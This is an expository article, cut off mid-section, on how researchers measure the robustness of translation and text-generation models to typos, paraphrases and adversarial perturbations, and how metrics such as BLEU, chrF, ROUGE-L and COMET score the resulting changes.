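# Robustness of Language Models in Translation and Text Generation: What Is Measured and What Counts as a Flaw

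## What does it mean for a text generator to be robust?

In research on language models, robustness is a model's ability to keep working well when its input contains typos, unusual wording or informal language. Changing a single letter can cause a mistranslation. Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, gave a translation system the Finnish sentence "Se kyllä tuntuu sangen luultavalta" and got back "It certainly seems very likely." When they misspelled *tuntuu* ("seems") as *tumtuu*, which resembles *tummuu* ("darkens"), the translation became "It will probably darken quite probably."

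The human reference translation was "It certainly seems probable." The system's first attempt does not match that either, since it has "very likely" instead of "probable". Measuring robustness is difficult largely because a score has to distinguish a harmless difference like this from an error like "darken", which ruins the sentence.

A perturbation is a controlled change to the clean input x, such as a typo, a synonym or a paraphrase, that produces the perturbed input x′. The model outputs y for x and y′ for x′. Researchers score these outputs against r, a human-written reference.

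Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, did the most to make the subject prominent. They started from an internet meme, a paragraph of scrambled words which claims that readers need only the first and last letter of each word in the right place. A German speaker who had never seen the meme translated a German version of it without trouble. Google Translate, in February 2018, produced a sentence about "advancing the boulders in a Wrot". Belinkov and Bisk then measured the effect on three translation systems using TED talks and BLEU, which scores the short runs of words that an output shares with the reference on a scale from 0 to 100. One system, Nematus, scored 34.2 on clean German. Its score fell to 3.4 when they swapped two neighbouring letters in every word of four letters or more, and to 10.7 when they replaced about 40% of the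 words with real misspellings collected from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays. Few people type that badly, but the scores also dropped substantially when the share of altered words was small.

Belinkov and Bisk said they wanted to start a conversation. Michel and Neubig (2018), in *MTNT*, called the work a good first step but objected that errors inside single words leave out most of what is odd about language on the internet, such as slang, emojis, dialect and sentences that mix two languages. A shared task on robust translation followed a year later and drew 23 submissions from 11 teams, as Li, Michel and colleagues (2019) report in *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*. Researchers still cite Belinkov and Bisk as a starting point, for example in *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026). But the systems Belinkov and Bisk tested are outdated and none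 was a large language model, so their scores are no guide to how current models behave.

### One right label, many right texts

Robustness is easiest to define for classification, where a model picks its answer from a fixed list. If a model labels a review "positive" before a typo is added and "negative" after, its answer has changed, and nobody has to judge whether two different wordings mean the same thing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) made this comparison into a standard procedure called the invariance test. The tester alters the text in a way that does not change the correct label, then checks that the model's prediction stays the same, which can be done without knowing the correct label.

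Multiple-choice questions work much the same way. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. A drop in score under such a change is therefore clearly a loss, whatever its cause, and strong models still show such drops. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful of the word-level changes (typos, split words, extra spaces) lowered scores by an average of 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, both from 2025.

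A model writes a translation or summary instead of choosing it from a list, and researchers judge such outputs mainly by human ratings and metrics. A human rating is a reader's verdict on an output, usually a number on a scale. A metric is an automatic procedure that computes a number, in most cases by comparing the output with the reference r. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and raters disagree with one another. Metrics are cheap and repeatable, but a metric that uses one reference compares the output with only one of the possible right answers.

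In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to list every correct English translation of 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged about 24 words. Annotators typed in the English equivalents of each phrase and then of longer and longer stretches, and software combined these into whole sentences. With all the annotators' work pooled, the median Arabic sentence had about 210 billion translations and the median Chinese sentence about 850 billion, though some were clumsy or ungrammatical. The sets were still incomplete. Translations that other people had made independently needed edits amounting to 19% of their length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese to match anything in the set. About half of those edits were minor, such as an optional "the" or "this" in place of "that".

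In the same study, human translations from Arabic scored about 40 out of 100 on BLEU against a single reference, and machine translations scored about 31. Human raters, also using a 100-point scale, put the human translations within about 5 points of perfect and the machine translations about 50 points away. So an excellent translation can score low against one reference, and replacing y with an equally good y′ can raise or lower the score for reasons that don't matter to a reader. The usual remedy is to collect more references. *PaliBench* (2026), a benchmark for translating Buddhist texts from Pali, uses several independent translations of each passage because scoring against a single one penalises legitimate alternatives.

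In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) define robustness separately for fixed-choice tasks and open-ended generation. Fixed-choice tasks require high accuracy with minimal loss, while open-ended generation requires responses that keep the key information and stay on the original task. Their test of the second requirement is narrower than its wording. They take prompts with conditions that a program can check, such as "give exactly two different responses", change the condition (two becomes four), and change the check to match. This tests whether a model obeys a new request, but not whether it would answer the same request as well after a typo.

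### Where a perturbation can enter

The translation systems of 2018 received only a source text, whereas a language model receives one long prompt, any part of which can contain an error.

The *source text* is the text to be translated or summarised, like the Finnish sentence above. The *instruction* is the part of the prompt that tells the model what to do with the source text. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that spelling-type errors in the instruction harmed translations while phrasing errors did not, and that the choice of prompt mattered more than either kind of error.

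A prompt may also include *worked examples*, pairs of inputs and finished outputs that show the model what is wanted. In *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*, Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023) found that GPT-3 translated almost as well as before when they corrupted the source side of the examples, but that corrupting the translations could damage its output drastically. They concluded that the model learns mainly from the translations, which show what the output text should look like. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024) also reports that wrong outputs in the examples clearly hurt generation, and that more of them hurt it more, whereas earlier studies of classification had found that wrong labels had fairly little effect. Both results concern older models.

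Many systems search a collection of documents and paste what they find into the prompt. This *retrieved material* can be badly worded, off the subject or missing the answer. *RARE* (2025) perturbs the user's question and the retrieved documents separately. One change to the documents rewords a passage by translating it into another language and back, and another deletes the sentence that contains the answer. Only the rewording could count as meaning-preserving, because after the deletion the best response may well be that the documents do not contain the answer. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that models easily make mistakes when irrelevant documents or bits of chat surround the question.

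### Three senses of robustness

Researchers use the one word for three properties.

- **Good quality on noisy input.** The output y′ is good, whatever y was like.
- **Little loss relative to clean input.** The output y′ is about as good as y.
- **Stable output.** The text of y′ is close to the text of y.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A medicine leaflet in a foreign language has a line meaning "Do not take the tablets on an empty stomach", and someone adds a typo to that line. Three models translate both versions, and a reader rates each translation out of 100.

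| Model | Output for x | Output for x′ | Which sense holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Do not take the tablets on an empty stomach. (98) | Eat something before you take tablets. (80) | Good quality only |
| B | The tablets have no stomach. (10) | Never empty the medicine. (10) | Little loss only |
| C | Do not take the tablets on an empty stomach. (98) | Do take the tablets on an empty stomach. (5) | Stable output only |

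Model A still gives usable advice, but its score drops 18 points and nearly every word changes. Model B loses no points because it had none. Model C keeps eight of its nine words but loses "not", which reverses the meaning. Comparing whole outputs can miss changes like Model C's, which is a known weakness of the method. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) points out that a response can stay similar overall while it drifts on one critical name, relation or conclusion.

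The relevant sense of robustness depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a system for social media posts wants good output on those posts. MTNT, Michel and Neubig's collection of Reddit comments with professional translations, reflects this sense. The comments have no clean versions, so a model's output on them can't be compared with its output on clean input. A poor score may therefore come from a fragile model or simply from a weak one.

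Niu and colleagues proposed measuring relative loss for that reason. In their hypothetical example, one system falls from 40 to 38 BLEU under a perturbation while another stays at 37. The first is still the better choice for translating noisy text, but it is more sensitive to the perturbation. Real models can show a similar pattern, at least in classification. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models at sorting users' requests by purpose. The most accurate on clean text, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost nearly nine times as much to typos as the related Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The factor of nine is rough because the test used only 500 requests and one random set of typos, but a good clean score evidently did not guarantee a small loss.

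Stability is practical to measure because anyone can compare y with y′ without paying for references. Niu and colleagues call it consistency, and hold that it is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, because a good translation can take many forms. They are plainly right that it isn't necessary. But as model C shows, it is safe to treat stability as sufficient only when the two outputs are practically identical. Even then, it shows only that quality hasn't dropped, since both translations may be equally bad. Stability is also not always desirable. *SCORE* (2026), a method for evaluating answers about natural hazards, checks that an answer stays much the same when the question is paraphrased, and also that it changes when the question names a different hazard or place. The second check is needed because a model that gave every question the same answer would pass the first.

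### Two recent definitions

Definitions of robustness often don't distinguish stability from correctness. Kumar and Mishra's survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), describes robustness as the degree to which an output "remains stable or correct", even though a stable output can be wrong. A second survey, *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), also accepts either consistent results or a smaller loss of performance. Kumar and Mishra complain that the lack of a standard definition makes studies hard to compare.

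Two more detailed proposals define robustness one way and measure it another. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, define it as the ability to give accurate and relevant responses to perturbed text, which is the first sense, good quality on noisy input. But their score measures whether the response changes. For questions with a known answer, it is the share of cases in which the model's response stays the same. For open-ended tasks, a second language model compares the two responses, and the score is the share of cases it rates as a tie. This allows for harmless rewording, which is an advantage over counting shared words. However, two equally bad responses also tie, and a response that improves counts against the model.

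The models Huang and colleagues tested scored between 89% and 99% on questions with known answers and between 52% and 71% on open-ended tasks. This gap may overstate how much more fragile models are when they write freely, because a tie between two long texts is a different and probably harder standard than an unchanged label. Huang and colleagues also had to leave nine of their 19 models out of the open-ended comparison because they could not switch off the randomness in those models' word choice. Those models' outputs might have differed even when the input was the same, and this variation would have looked like sensitivity to the perturbation.

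Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, likewise begins with correctness: a robust model preserves correct behaviour under small changes to its input. The measure he proposes for text generation, however, concerns the probabilities from which a model picks each next word (strictly, each token, a word or piece of a word). It works as follows. Fix one response to the clean input x, normally the one the model itself produces when it always takes the most probable token. Go through that response token by token and record the model's probabilities for the next token, once with x in the prompt and once with x′, keeping the preceding part of the response the same. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities at each step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and average over the steps to get D(x, x′). The score is then

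R = average over x of [1 − the largest D(x, x′) among the permitted perturbations x′].

A score of 1 means that no permitted perturbation changes the model's probabilities. Because both runs follow the same response, an early change of wording cannot grow into a large difference later, as it can when two finished texts are compared. The measure can also detect shifts too small to alter the output. But it does not account for correctness, so a model that is confidently wrong about both x and x′ can score 1. The score can also fall when a reader would accept either wording. For example, if a typo changes the probabilities after "It certainly seems very" from 60% "likely" and 30% "probable" to 30% "likely" and 60% "probable", the distance at that step is about 0.07.

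A perturbation that improves the output therefore lowers the score under both schemes. Huang and colleagues found that their judge sometimes preferred the response to the perturbed input, though it preferred the response to the clean input considerably more often.

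## Which changes to the input should leave the output's meaning unchanged?

If a change to the input alters its meaning, a good model's output should change too. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, give the example of changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", which replaces one word and reverses the meaning. A system that translates both sentences correctly will produce different translations, so a researcher who scores the second translation against the reference for the first sentence will wrongly record a failure.

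Michel and colleagues study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model fail. Earlier studies that attacked translation systems, including Belinkov and Bisk's, mostly measured the damage to the output and did not check whether the altered input kept its meaning. Michel and colleagues propose that an adversarial example should be "meaning-preserving on the source side, but meaning-destroying on the target side". They reason that a good model, given two sentences with the same meaning, should produce two outputs with the same meaning. This is a weaker requirement than stable output, because the wording can still differ.

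To apply the criterion, they rate the similarity of x and x′ from 0 to 1 and add the share of its score that the output loses. The attack succeeds if the sum is above 1, which means the output lost a larger share of its score than the input lost in similarity. Against one French-to-English system, an attack that could substitute any three words in a sentence cut the output's score by 26%, but the source similarity was only 0.74, so the sum fell just short of 1. Swapping letters inside three words cut the score by 24% with a source similarity of 0.87, so that attack succeeded.

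### How safely each kind of change keeps the meaning

No kind of perturbation is safe in every case, as some invented examples show.

| Change | Meaning kept | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | "medicine" → "medicnie" | "The doctor prescribed it" → "The doctor proscribed it" |
| Case and punctuation | "Take two daily." → "take two daily" | "The passengers, who had tickets, boarded" → "The passengers who had tickets boarded" |
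| Synonym | "a light meal" → "a small meal" | "a light meal" → "a pale meal" |
| Paraphrase | "You may leave after the test" → "After the test, you can go" | "You may leave after the test" → "You must leave after the test" |
| Dialect | "pavement" → "sidewalk" | "They tabled the motion" (put it up for debate in Britain, postponed it in America) |

Misspellings are the type of change least likely to alter the input's meaning. A scrambled word is usually not a real word, so readers look for the one the writer meant. Michel and colleagues cite psychological research from 1981 which found that swapped letters inside a word do not trouble readers much. A typo can change the meaning if it spells a different word, but software can screen for such typos by rejecting any misspelling that appears in a dictionary. Changes to case and punctuation also tend to preserve meaning, but a dictionary is little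 help in finding the exceptions.

Synonyms are riskier because few words are interchangeable in every context. Michel and colleagues tested one attack that could replace a word only with one of its ten nearest neighbours in the translation model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") it replaced "Pourquoi" with "interrogez" ("interrogate"). Both words have to do with asking, but they are not synonyms. Opposites are often close neighbours too, because they occur in similar sentences.

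A careful paraphrase of a whole sentence can be more likely to preserve its meaning than swapping single words without considering the context. But a paraphrase also changes more at once, and it is easy to miss a change in meaning, such as from "may" to "must". Whether a change of dialect preserves the meaning depends on the reader. Slang and emojis are even harder to judge because it is often unclear how to translate them correctly.

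### Asking readers

The most direct way to find out whether a perturbation kept the meaning is to show people both versions. Michel and colleagues wrote a six-level scale for this:

- **0:** the meanings are completely different, or one sentence is nonsense
- **1:** same topic, different meaning
- **2:** some of the key information differs
- **3:** same key information, different details
- **4:** essentially the same meaning, but some of the wording is unnatural
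- **5:** essentially the same meaning, and both sentences are well formed

A harmless typo presumably belongs at level 4, though the raters received no specific guidance on typos.

French speakers rated 900 pairs of clean and perturbed source sentences, with one, two or three words altered. The unrestricted attack, the nearest-neighbour attack and letter swaps each supplied a third of the pairs. English speakers rated 1,200 pairs, each made up of a reference and a machine translation. The machine translation was of a perturbed sentence in 900 pairs and a clean one in 300. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed.

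Michel and colleagues then checked how well three surface metrics, BLEU, METEOR and chrF, correlated with these ratings. METEOR matches single words and accepts synonyms and other forms of the same word, while chrF counts shared runs of characters. A correlation of 1 would mean that a metric rose and fell exactly in line with the ratings, and 0 would mean there was no such relation.

| Pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
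|---|---|---|---|
| French source sentences | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| French source sentences, letter swaps only | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF did best, though its lead over METEOR in English was too small to be statistically significant. But 0.586 is only a moderate correlation, and for letter swaps, the perturbation that seems safest, it was just 0.383.

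They also report that 90% of the French pairs that readers rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78. This does not justify accepting every perturbation that scores above 78, because many pairs with different meanings could also score that high. Deleting "not" from "Do not take the tablets on an empty stomach", for example, reverses the instruction but gives a chrF of about 85.

A cut-off would also reject good test cases. In one example from Michel and colleagues, "C'était en Juillet 1969" ("It was in July 1969") became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969". A French reader would have no trouble with this, but the chrF is only 54 because two misspellings are a large part of a short sentence. The translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", losing the month. By the human standard this is a clear failure of robustness, but the paper lists it as an unsuccessful attack because the source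 similarity was low and the damaged translation scored no worse against the reference than the good one had.

Perturbations that change the meaning can also harm training data. Developers often train a system on perturbed sentences paired with the original references to make it more robust. When Michel and colleagues trained a French-to-English system only on sentences from the unrestricted attack, its chrF on clean text fell from 55.7 to 53.4. With letter swaps, it scored 55.6. They attributed the difference to pairs in which the reference was no longer an acceptable translation of the altered sentence.

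### When the perturbation changes the right answer

Some attacks are designed to cause one particular error. A common version tries to make a chosen word appear in the translation although it is not in the reference, and another tries to make a word from the reference disappear. Both use the reference for the clean input x, so they assume that the changed input x′ has the same meaning. *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this the label-preserving assumption and shows that the attacks often break it. In one of its examples, the goal was to make the Chinese word for "sleeping" appear, and the attack put "sleeping" into the English sentence. The system translated the word correctly, but the test counted this as an error. In another, the attack deleted "working" from the English sentence, and the test counted the absence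 of the Chinese word for "working" as an error.

To see how common this was, Wu and colleagues attacked an English-to-Chinese system on 1,418 news sentences. They used a bilingual dictionary to find the successful attacks that had added the chosen word to the source text or removed it. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Attack | Goal | Reported success | Invalid share of successes | Success without invalid cases |
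|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTextFooler | Word appears | 0.9% | 25% | 0.6% |
| Seq2Sick | Word appears | 59% | 44% | 33% |
| Random replacement | Word disappears | 54% | 64% | 19% |
| WTextFooler | Word disappears | 85% | 61% | 33% |
| Targeted Flips | Word disappears | 46% | 68% | 15% |

Random replacement, which replaces 30% of the input words at random, had a higher reported success rate than Targeted Flips, a method designed for the purpose. Replacing that much of a sentence has a fair chance of removing any given word. The true share of invalid cases may be even higher, because the dictionary check covers only the chosen word and would miss a "not" removed elsewhere.

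Wu and colleagues' remedy is to choose a word in the source text that the attack may not change. The attack succeeds only if none of that word's dictionary translations appears in the output, and the altered sentence must still be fluent and make sense. Under these rules, random replacement succeeded against the same system 11% of the time, although the test cases were not quite the same. Changes to the rest of the sentence can still affect the protected word's meaning. If "kicked" is protected and "he kicked the ball" becomes "he kicked the bucket", a correct Chinese translation would probably not mention kicking.

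The same mistake is easy to make outside translation. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B grade students' short answers to science questions, then perturbed the answers with a software library. Typos made the grades less accurate, and paraphrases had almost no effect. Synonym substitution did the most harm, so the paper's abstract describes the model as sensitive to it.

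Two cases in the appendix put this in doubt. In one, the software changed a student's correct answer, "The motor will go on", to "The alarm will go off". The model rightly marked the changed answer wrong, but the experiment recorded a loss of accuracy. In the other, an answer about the hardness of topaz came out with phrases like "none others them same materials". Marking that wrong is also defensible, but the model's stated reason was that the student had named quartz, a word that does not appear in the answer. That is a real fault, and the accuracy score counts it the same way as a fair rejection. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that altered meaning or broken grammar may explain the drop. People would have to grade the perturbed answers again to find out how much of it they explain.

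More careful attack methods are designed to prevent such accidents. *TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) penalises substitutes that a language model represents as unlike the original word, and sentences to which the model assigns low probability. Sadrizadeh and colleagues note that changing a single word can significantly change a sentence's meaning, yet their examples of small perturbations include a different name, tense, gender or number. They reasonably expect a system that translates a medical text well to still translate it well when the patient's name changes. But the correct translation then contains the new name, so the old reference translation is now wrong.

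### Can a round trip replace the requirement?

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, drop the requirement that x′ mean the same as x. They argue that the requirement rules out too many useful test sentences and is hard to guarantee, since even a small change can reverse the meaning of a text. They build on a method from Zhang and colleagues (2021) that translates each input into the other language and back, then compares the result with the original input.

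Let f be the system under test and g a second system that translates in the opposite direction. The reconstructions are x̂ = g(f(x)) and x̂′ = g(f(x′)). With sim standing for the BLEU score between two texts, the loss on the source side is

d_source = [sim(x, x̂) − sim(x′, x̂′)] / sim(x, x̂).

In the paper's example, a Chinese word meaning "light" replaces one meaning "huge". This changes the sentence's meaning, but that does not matter because the new sentence's translation is not compared with the old reference. If f mistranslates "light", translating the output back into Chinese is unlikely to recover the word.

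The weakness is that g can make mistakes too. In this very example f translated the new sentence well and g garbled it on the way back, so the test blamed the wrong system. Lai and colleagues therefore add a second round trip that starts from the other language. It takes the reference r to r̂ = f(g(r)) and the output y′ to ŷ′ = f(g(y′)):

d_target = [sim(r, r̂) − sim(y′, ŷ′)] / sim(r, r̂).

Lai and colleagues accept x′ as a genuine adversarial example only if d_source is above one threshold and d_target is below another. A low d_target suggests that g can handle y′, in which case the loss on the first trip must have come from f. The second check removed about 10% of the candidates as fake. They admit that it can also discard genuine ones, because f is also used in the second trip and its errors there raise d_target.

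The method avoids the problem of the outdated reference, but it would not work for typos. A good system translates "medicnie" as if it were "medicine", so the reconstruction has the correct spelling and BLEU counts this as a mismatch with x′. A system would therefore score lower the better it handled typos. Lai and colleagues avoid this problem because they replace whole words and phrases. A reconstruction can also differ from the input simply because g produced a different wording, and in their Chinese-to-English experiments a d_source of 0.01, a relative fall of 1%, was enough to pass the first check.

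If x and x′ differ in meaning, x′ may be harder to translate, or may be nonsense. A low score then shows that the system did badly on a different sentence, not that it is sensitive to small changes.

Lai and colleagues change the reference along with the input when they make training data. In one pair, they changed the Chinese for "we resolutely support" to "we resolutely oppose", and a language model made the same change in the English reference. The reference stays usable as long as the model makes the right replacement, which somebody still has to check.

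### Rewordings that share a translation

Bremerman, Ren and May (2022), in *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation*, call natural, grammatical source sentences "natural asemantic variations" of one another if there is a group of translations, any of which is reasonable for any of the sentences. Replacing one such sentence with another should therefore leave the translation's meaning unchanged. For example, a Japanese speaker can say "she returned the book to me" with an informal verb ending, with a masculine word for "me", or with a form which implies that she did the speaker a favour. A Japanese reader notices each difference, but English has no concise way to express it, so the same English sentence will do for all of them.

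Whether a change to the input should alter the translation therefore depends on the target language. The masculine Japanese pronoun makes no difference to the English sentence "I am tired", but in French it determines whether the translation uses "fatigué", for a man, or "fatiguée", for a woman. Bremerman and colleagues make the same point about French sentences that put extra emphasis on the subject. That emphasis is hard to convey in written English, but some other languages mark it easily, so translations into them would need to change. So perturbations that are safe for one language pair may not be safe for another.

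The variants came from the language-learning company Duolingo, which had published English sentences with all the translations it accepted from learners, about 300 per sentence on average. Bremerman and colleagues used these translations as inputs and the English sentence as the reference. People wrote the inputs as translations of the same sentence, which is better evidence that they are equivalent than similar embeddings are.

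Some of the errors they found are unmistakable. M2M-100, a translation model that covers 100 languages and predates today's large language models, correctly translated a Portuguese request beginning with "por favor" as "Please don't wake her up now." When the request began with "por obséquio", a less common way to say please, it produced "For obsession, don't wake her up now." It also translated a Japanese sentence as "This is a type of tomato", but gave "Species of tomatoes" when the sentence left out its subject, as Japanese sentences often do.

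The definition still requires judgement in borderline cases. A translator of novels might well use rougher English for a character who uses the masculine pronoun. Bremerman and colleagues concede that translators can disagree about which sentences are equivalent.

### Changes that should alter the output

Tests that use only meaning-preserving changes cannot reveal when a model wrongly gives the same output after the meaning of the input has changed. *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance* (Gupta, 2020) tests for this error by replacing one word in a sentence so that the meaning changes but the grammar stays much the same, then looking for cases in which both sentences get the same translation. Starting from 200 English sentences, Gupta found 331 such cases in Google Translate's Hindi, Chinese and German output, and these revealed more than 100 translation errors.

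An identical translation is not always an error. German has a common word, "Schnecke", for both snails and slugs, so "I found a snail" and "I found a slug" can correctly share a translation. Here the message changes even though the translation need not, whereas the Japanese pronouns mark a distinction that the target language lacks without changing the basic message. The test can also miss errors. According to *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024), it simply compares strings, so a system that ignores the crucial word but changes a comma will pass.

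Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. They specify how two outputs should be related, given how the inputs differ, and need no reference. *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (2023) sorts five such methods for translation by the relation each one checks for, and several of these relations fall between "same" and "different". In *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, He, Meister and Su (2019) replace a word with another of the same part of speech and expect the two translations to have a similar sentence structure. If "The nurse closed the door" becomes "The nurse closed the window", one noun in the translation should change and the rest should stay the same. This test is stricter than checking only that the outputs differ, because it also specifies roughly where they should differ.

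The expected relation is looser for longer answers. *SCORE* applies both kinds of test to 1,412 questions about natural hazards and infrastructure. When the researchers paraphrased the questions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, both since superseded, gave answers very similar to their original ones, with average similarities between 0.86 and 0.89 out of 1. When the researchers changed the hazard or the place, similarity fell for both models, as it should, but less for Gemini. The researchers think this is probably because Gemini gave more generic advice, which needs little revision when the disaster changes. GPT-4o's answers also scored higher in a separate check for specific details, which supports this explanation.

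It is hard to know how much an answer should change. Advice on protecting a power grid from a hurricane should be largely the same for Miami and New Orleans, so some similarity is correct, but *SCORE* treats lower similarity as better without setting a minimum. If the question changed from a hurricane in Miami to a wildfire in San Diego, an answer about ice storms could score as well on this measure as a correct one. Distinguishing the two would require the framework's other scores, such as the one for relevance to the question.

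## How do reference-based metrics turn a changed output into a measured loss?

Even when a perturbation keeps the meaning of the input, the output usually changes somewhere. To measure any drop in quality, researchers use a metric to score the clean output y and the perturbed output y′ against the same reference r, then use a formula to turn the two scores into a loss. But the metric may give a bad translation a higher score than a good one, and different formulas can turn the same scores into a loss, a gain or no change.

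An invented example shows how the metrics work. The reference and the clean output are both "the meeting was moved from tuesday to friday", in lower case and without punctuation to keep the counting simple. Two different perturbations lead to these outputs:

- **Reversal:** "the meeting was moved from friday to tuesday"
- **Rewording:** "the tuesday meeting has been postponed until friday"

Anyone who trusts the reversal will turn up on the wrong day. The rewording is correct.

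### BLEU

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) starts from the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. The metric compares n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. This cap lowers p₁ from 1 to 2/7 when the output "the the the the the the the" is compared with the reference "the cat is on the mat".

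| Precision | Reversal | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ (single words) | 8/8 | 4/8 |
| p₂ (pairs) | 4/7 | 0/7 |
| p₃ (runs of three) | 3/6 | 0/6 |
| p₄ (runs of four) | 2/5 | 0/5 |

The score is

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

BP is the brevity penalty, which is needed because a two-word output such as "of the" can have perfect precision against a long reference. BP is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − |r|/|y|) otherwise, where |r| and |y| are the lengths of the reference and the output in words. Both outputs here have eight words, like the reference, so BP is 1.

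The reversal scores 100 × (1 × 0.571 × 0.5 × 0.4)^(1/4), or about 58. The rewording scores 0, because a single zero among the precisions makes the whole product zero. Papineni and colleagues knew that a zero had this effect, but they designed the formula for whole test sets. They add up the matches and the n-grams over all the sentences before dividing, so a zero is very rare. Software that scores single sentences usually replaces the zeros with small values, which is called smoothing. One common method would give the rewording about 8, still far below the reversal.

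BLEU penalises legitimate differences in wording, as the paper that introduced it acknowledges. If every reference has "economy of East Asia", a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points. The paper expects these penalties to cancel out in comparisons between systems, because every system is scored against the same references, written by several translators with different styles. That argument is weaker for a robustness test with one reference. If slang in the input leads a system to translate more informally, its outputs may all move away from a formal reference together, so the penalties would not cancel out.

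### chrF and ROUGE-L

chrF applies a similar idea to characters, so a word with a different ending still gets partial credit. The usual version ignores spaces and uses runs of one to six characters. Its precision P is the share of the output's character runs that occur in the reference, averaged over the six lengths. Its recall R is the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output, averaged in the same way. The two combine as

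chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R).

Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* lists the standard setting as β = 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. For the reversal, precision and recall are both 0.834, so chrF is 83. For the rewording, precision is 0.354 and recall is 0.424, so chrF is 41.

ROUGE-L is common in summarisation. It is one of the measures that Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced for comparing machine summaries with human ones. It looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, then P = L/|y|, R = L/|r|, and the usual form of the score is

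ROUGE-L = 100 × 2 × P × R / (P + R).

The reversal shares "the meeting was moved from" with the reference, plus one more word, such as "friday", so L is 6 and the score is 75. The rewording shares only "the", "meeting" and "friday" in the same order, so L is 3 and the score is 37.5.

| Metric | Clean output | Reversal | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 100 | 58 | 0 |
| chrF | 100 | 83 | 41 |
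| ROUGE-L | 100 | 75 | 37.5 |

All three surface metrics give the correct sentence a larger loss than the wrong one. The wrong sentence has exactly the reference's words with two of them swapped, and the swap breaks only the matching sequences near the end.

### COMET

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, replaced the counting with a neural network that predicts how people would judge a translation. It has three inputs: the source text, the output and the reference. A pretrained multilingual language model converts each token of each text into an embedding, and averaging these gives one embedding per text. The network then receives

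- the embeddings of the output and the reference;
- the products of the output's embedding with those of the source and the reference, number by number;
- the absolute differences between the same pairs.

The network computes a single score from these. Training adjusts the network to minimize the mean of (predicted score − human score)² over a large set of translations that people have judged. Rei and colleagues trained one version on the amount of editing a translation needed before it was acceptable, and another on errors that annotators had marked. A major error counted as five minor ones, and a critical error as ten.

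We can't calculate COMET's scores for the meeting example by hand. Because embeddings represent meaning to some extent, "postponed until friday" can raise the score by resembling "moved to friday". How much the swapped days lower the score depends on what the network learned from its training data, and the design doesn't guarantee a large drop.

COMET matched human judgements better than BLEU did, but far from perfectly. Rei and colleagues tested the metrics on pairs of translations of the same sentence that human raters had scored more than 25 points apart. For English to German, their results imply that BLEU ranked about 62% of the pairs correctly, chrF 66%, and the version of COMET trained on marked errors 70%. The translation systems are now old, and this was an early version of COMET. But if a metric misranks three in ten clear-cut pairs, its score is poor evidence about any one sentence,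 though its average over many sentences may still be informative.

### What a second reference changes

Suppose a second translator had written "the meeting on tuesday has been postponed until friday". BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any reference, so the rewording's precisions rise to 8/8, 4/7, 3/6 and 2/5. The reversal happens to have the same precisions, so both sentences now score 58. The extra reference has removed the false loss for the correct sentence without lowering the score of the wrong one.

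More references also tend to raise scores. Papineni and colleagues report that one human translator, tested on about 500 sentences, scored 26 out of 100 against two references and 35 against four. Scores from tests with different numbers of references are therefore not comparable. To defend using a single reference, they report that three machine systems and two human translators kept the same order when one reference was picked at random for each news story. But those five differed greatly in quality. A robustness test often has to detect a much smaller difference between two outputs of one system, and the wording of a single reference can easily affect the score more than that difference does.

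### From two scores to one loss

Let q be the score of the clean output and q′ the score of the perturbed output. The simplest measure of degradation is the difference, q − q′. Niu and colleagues use a ratio instead, which they call ROBUST:

ROBUST = q′ / q.

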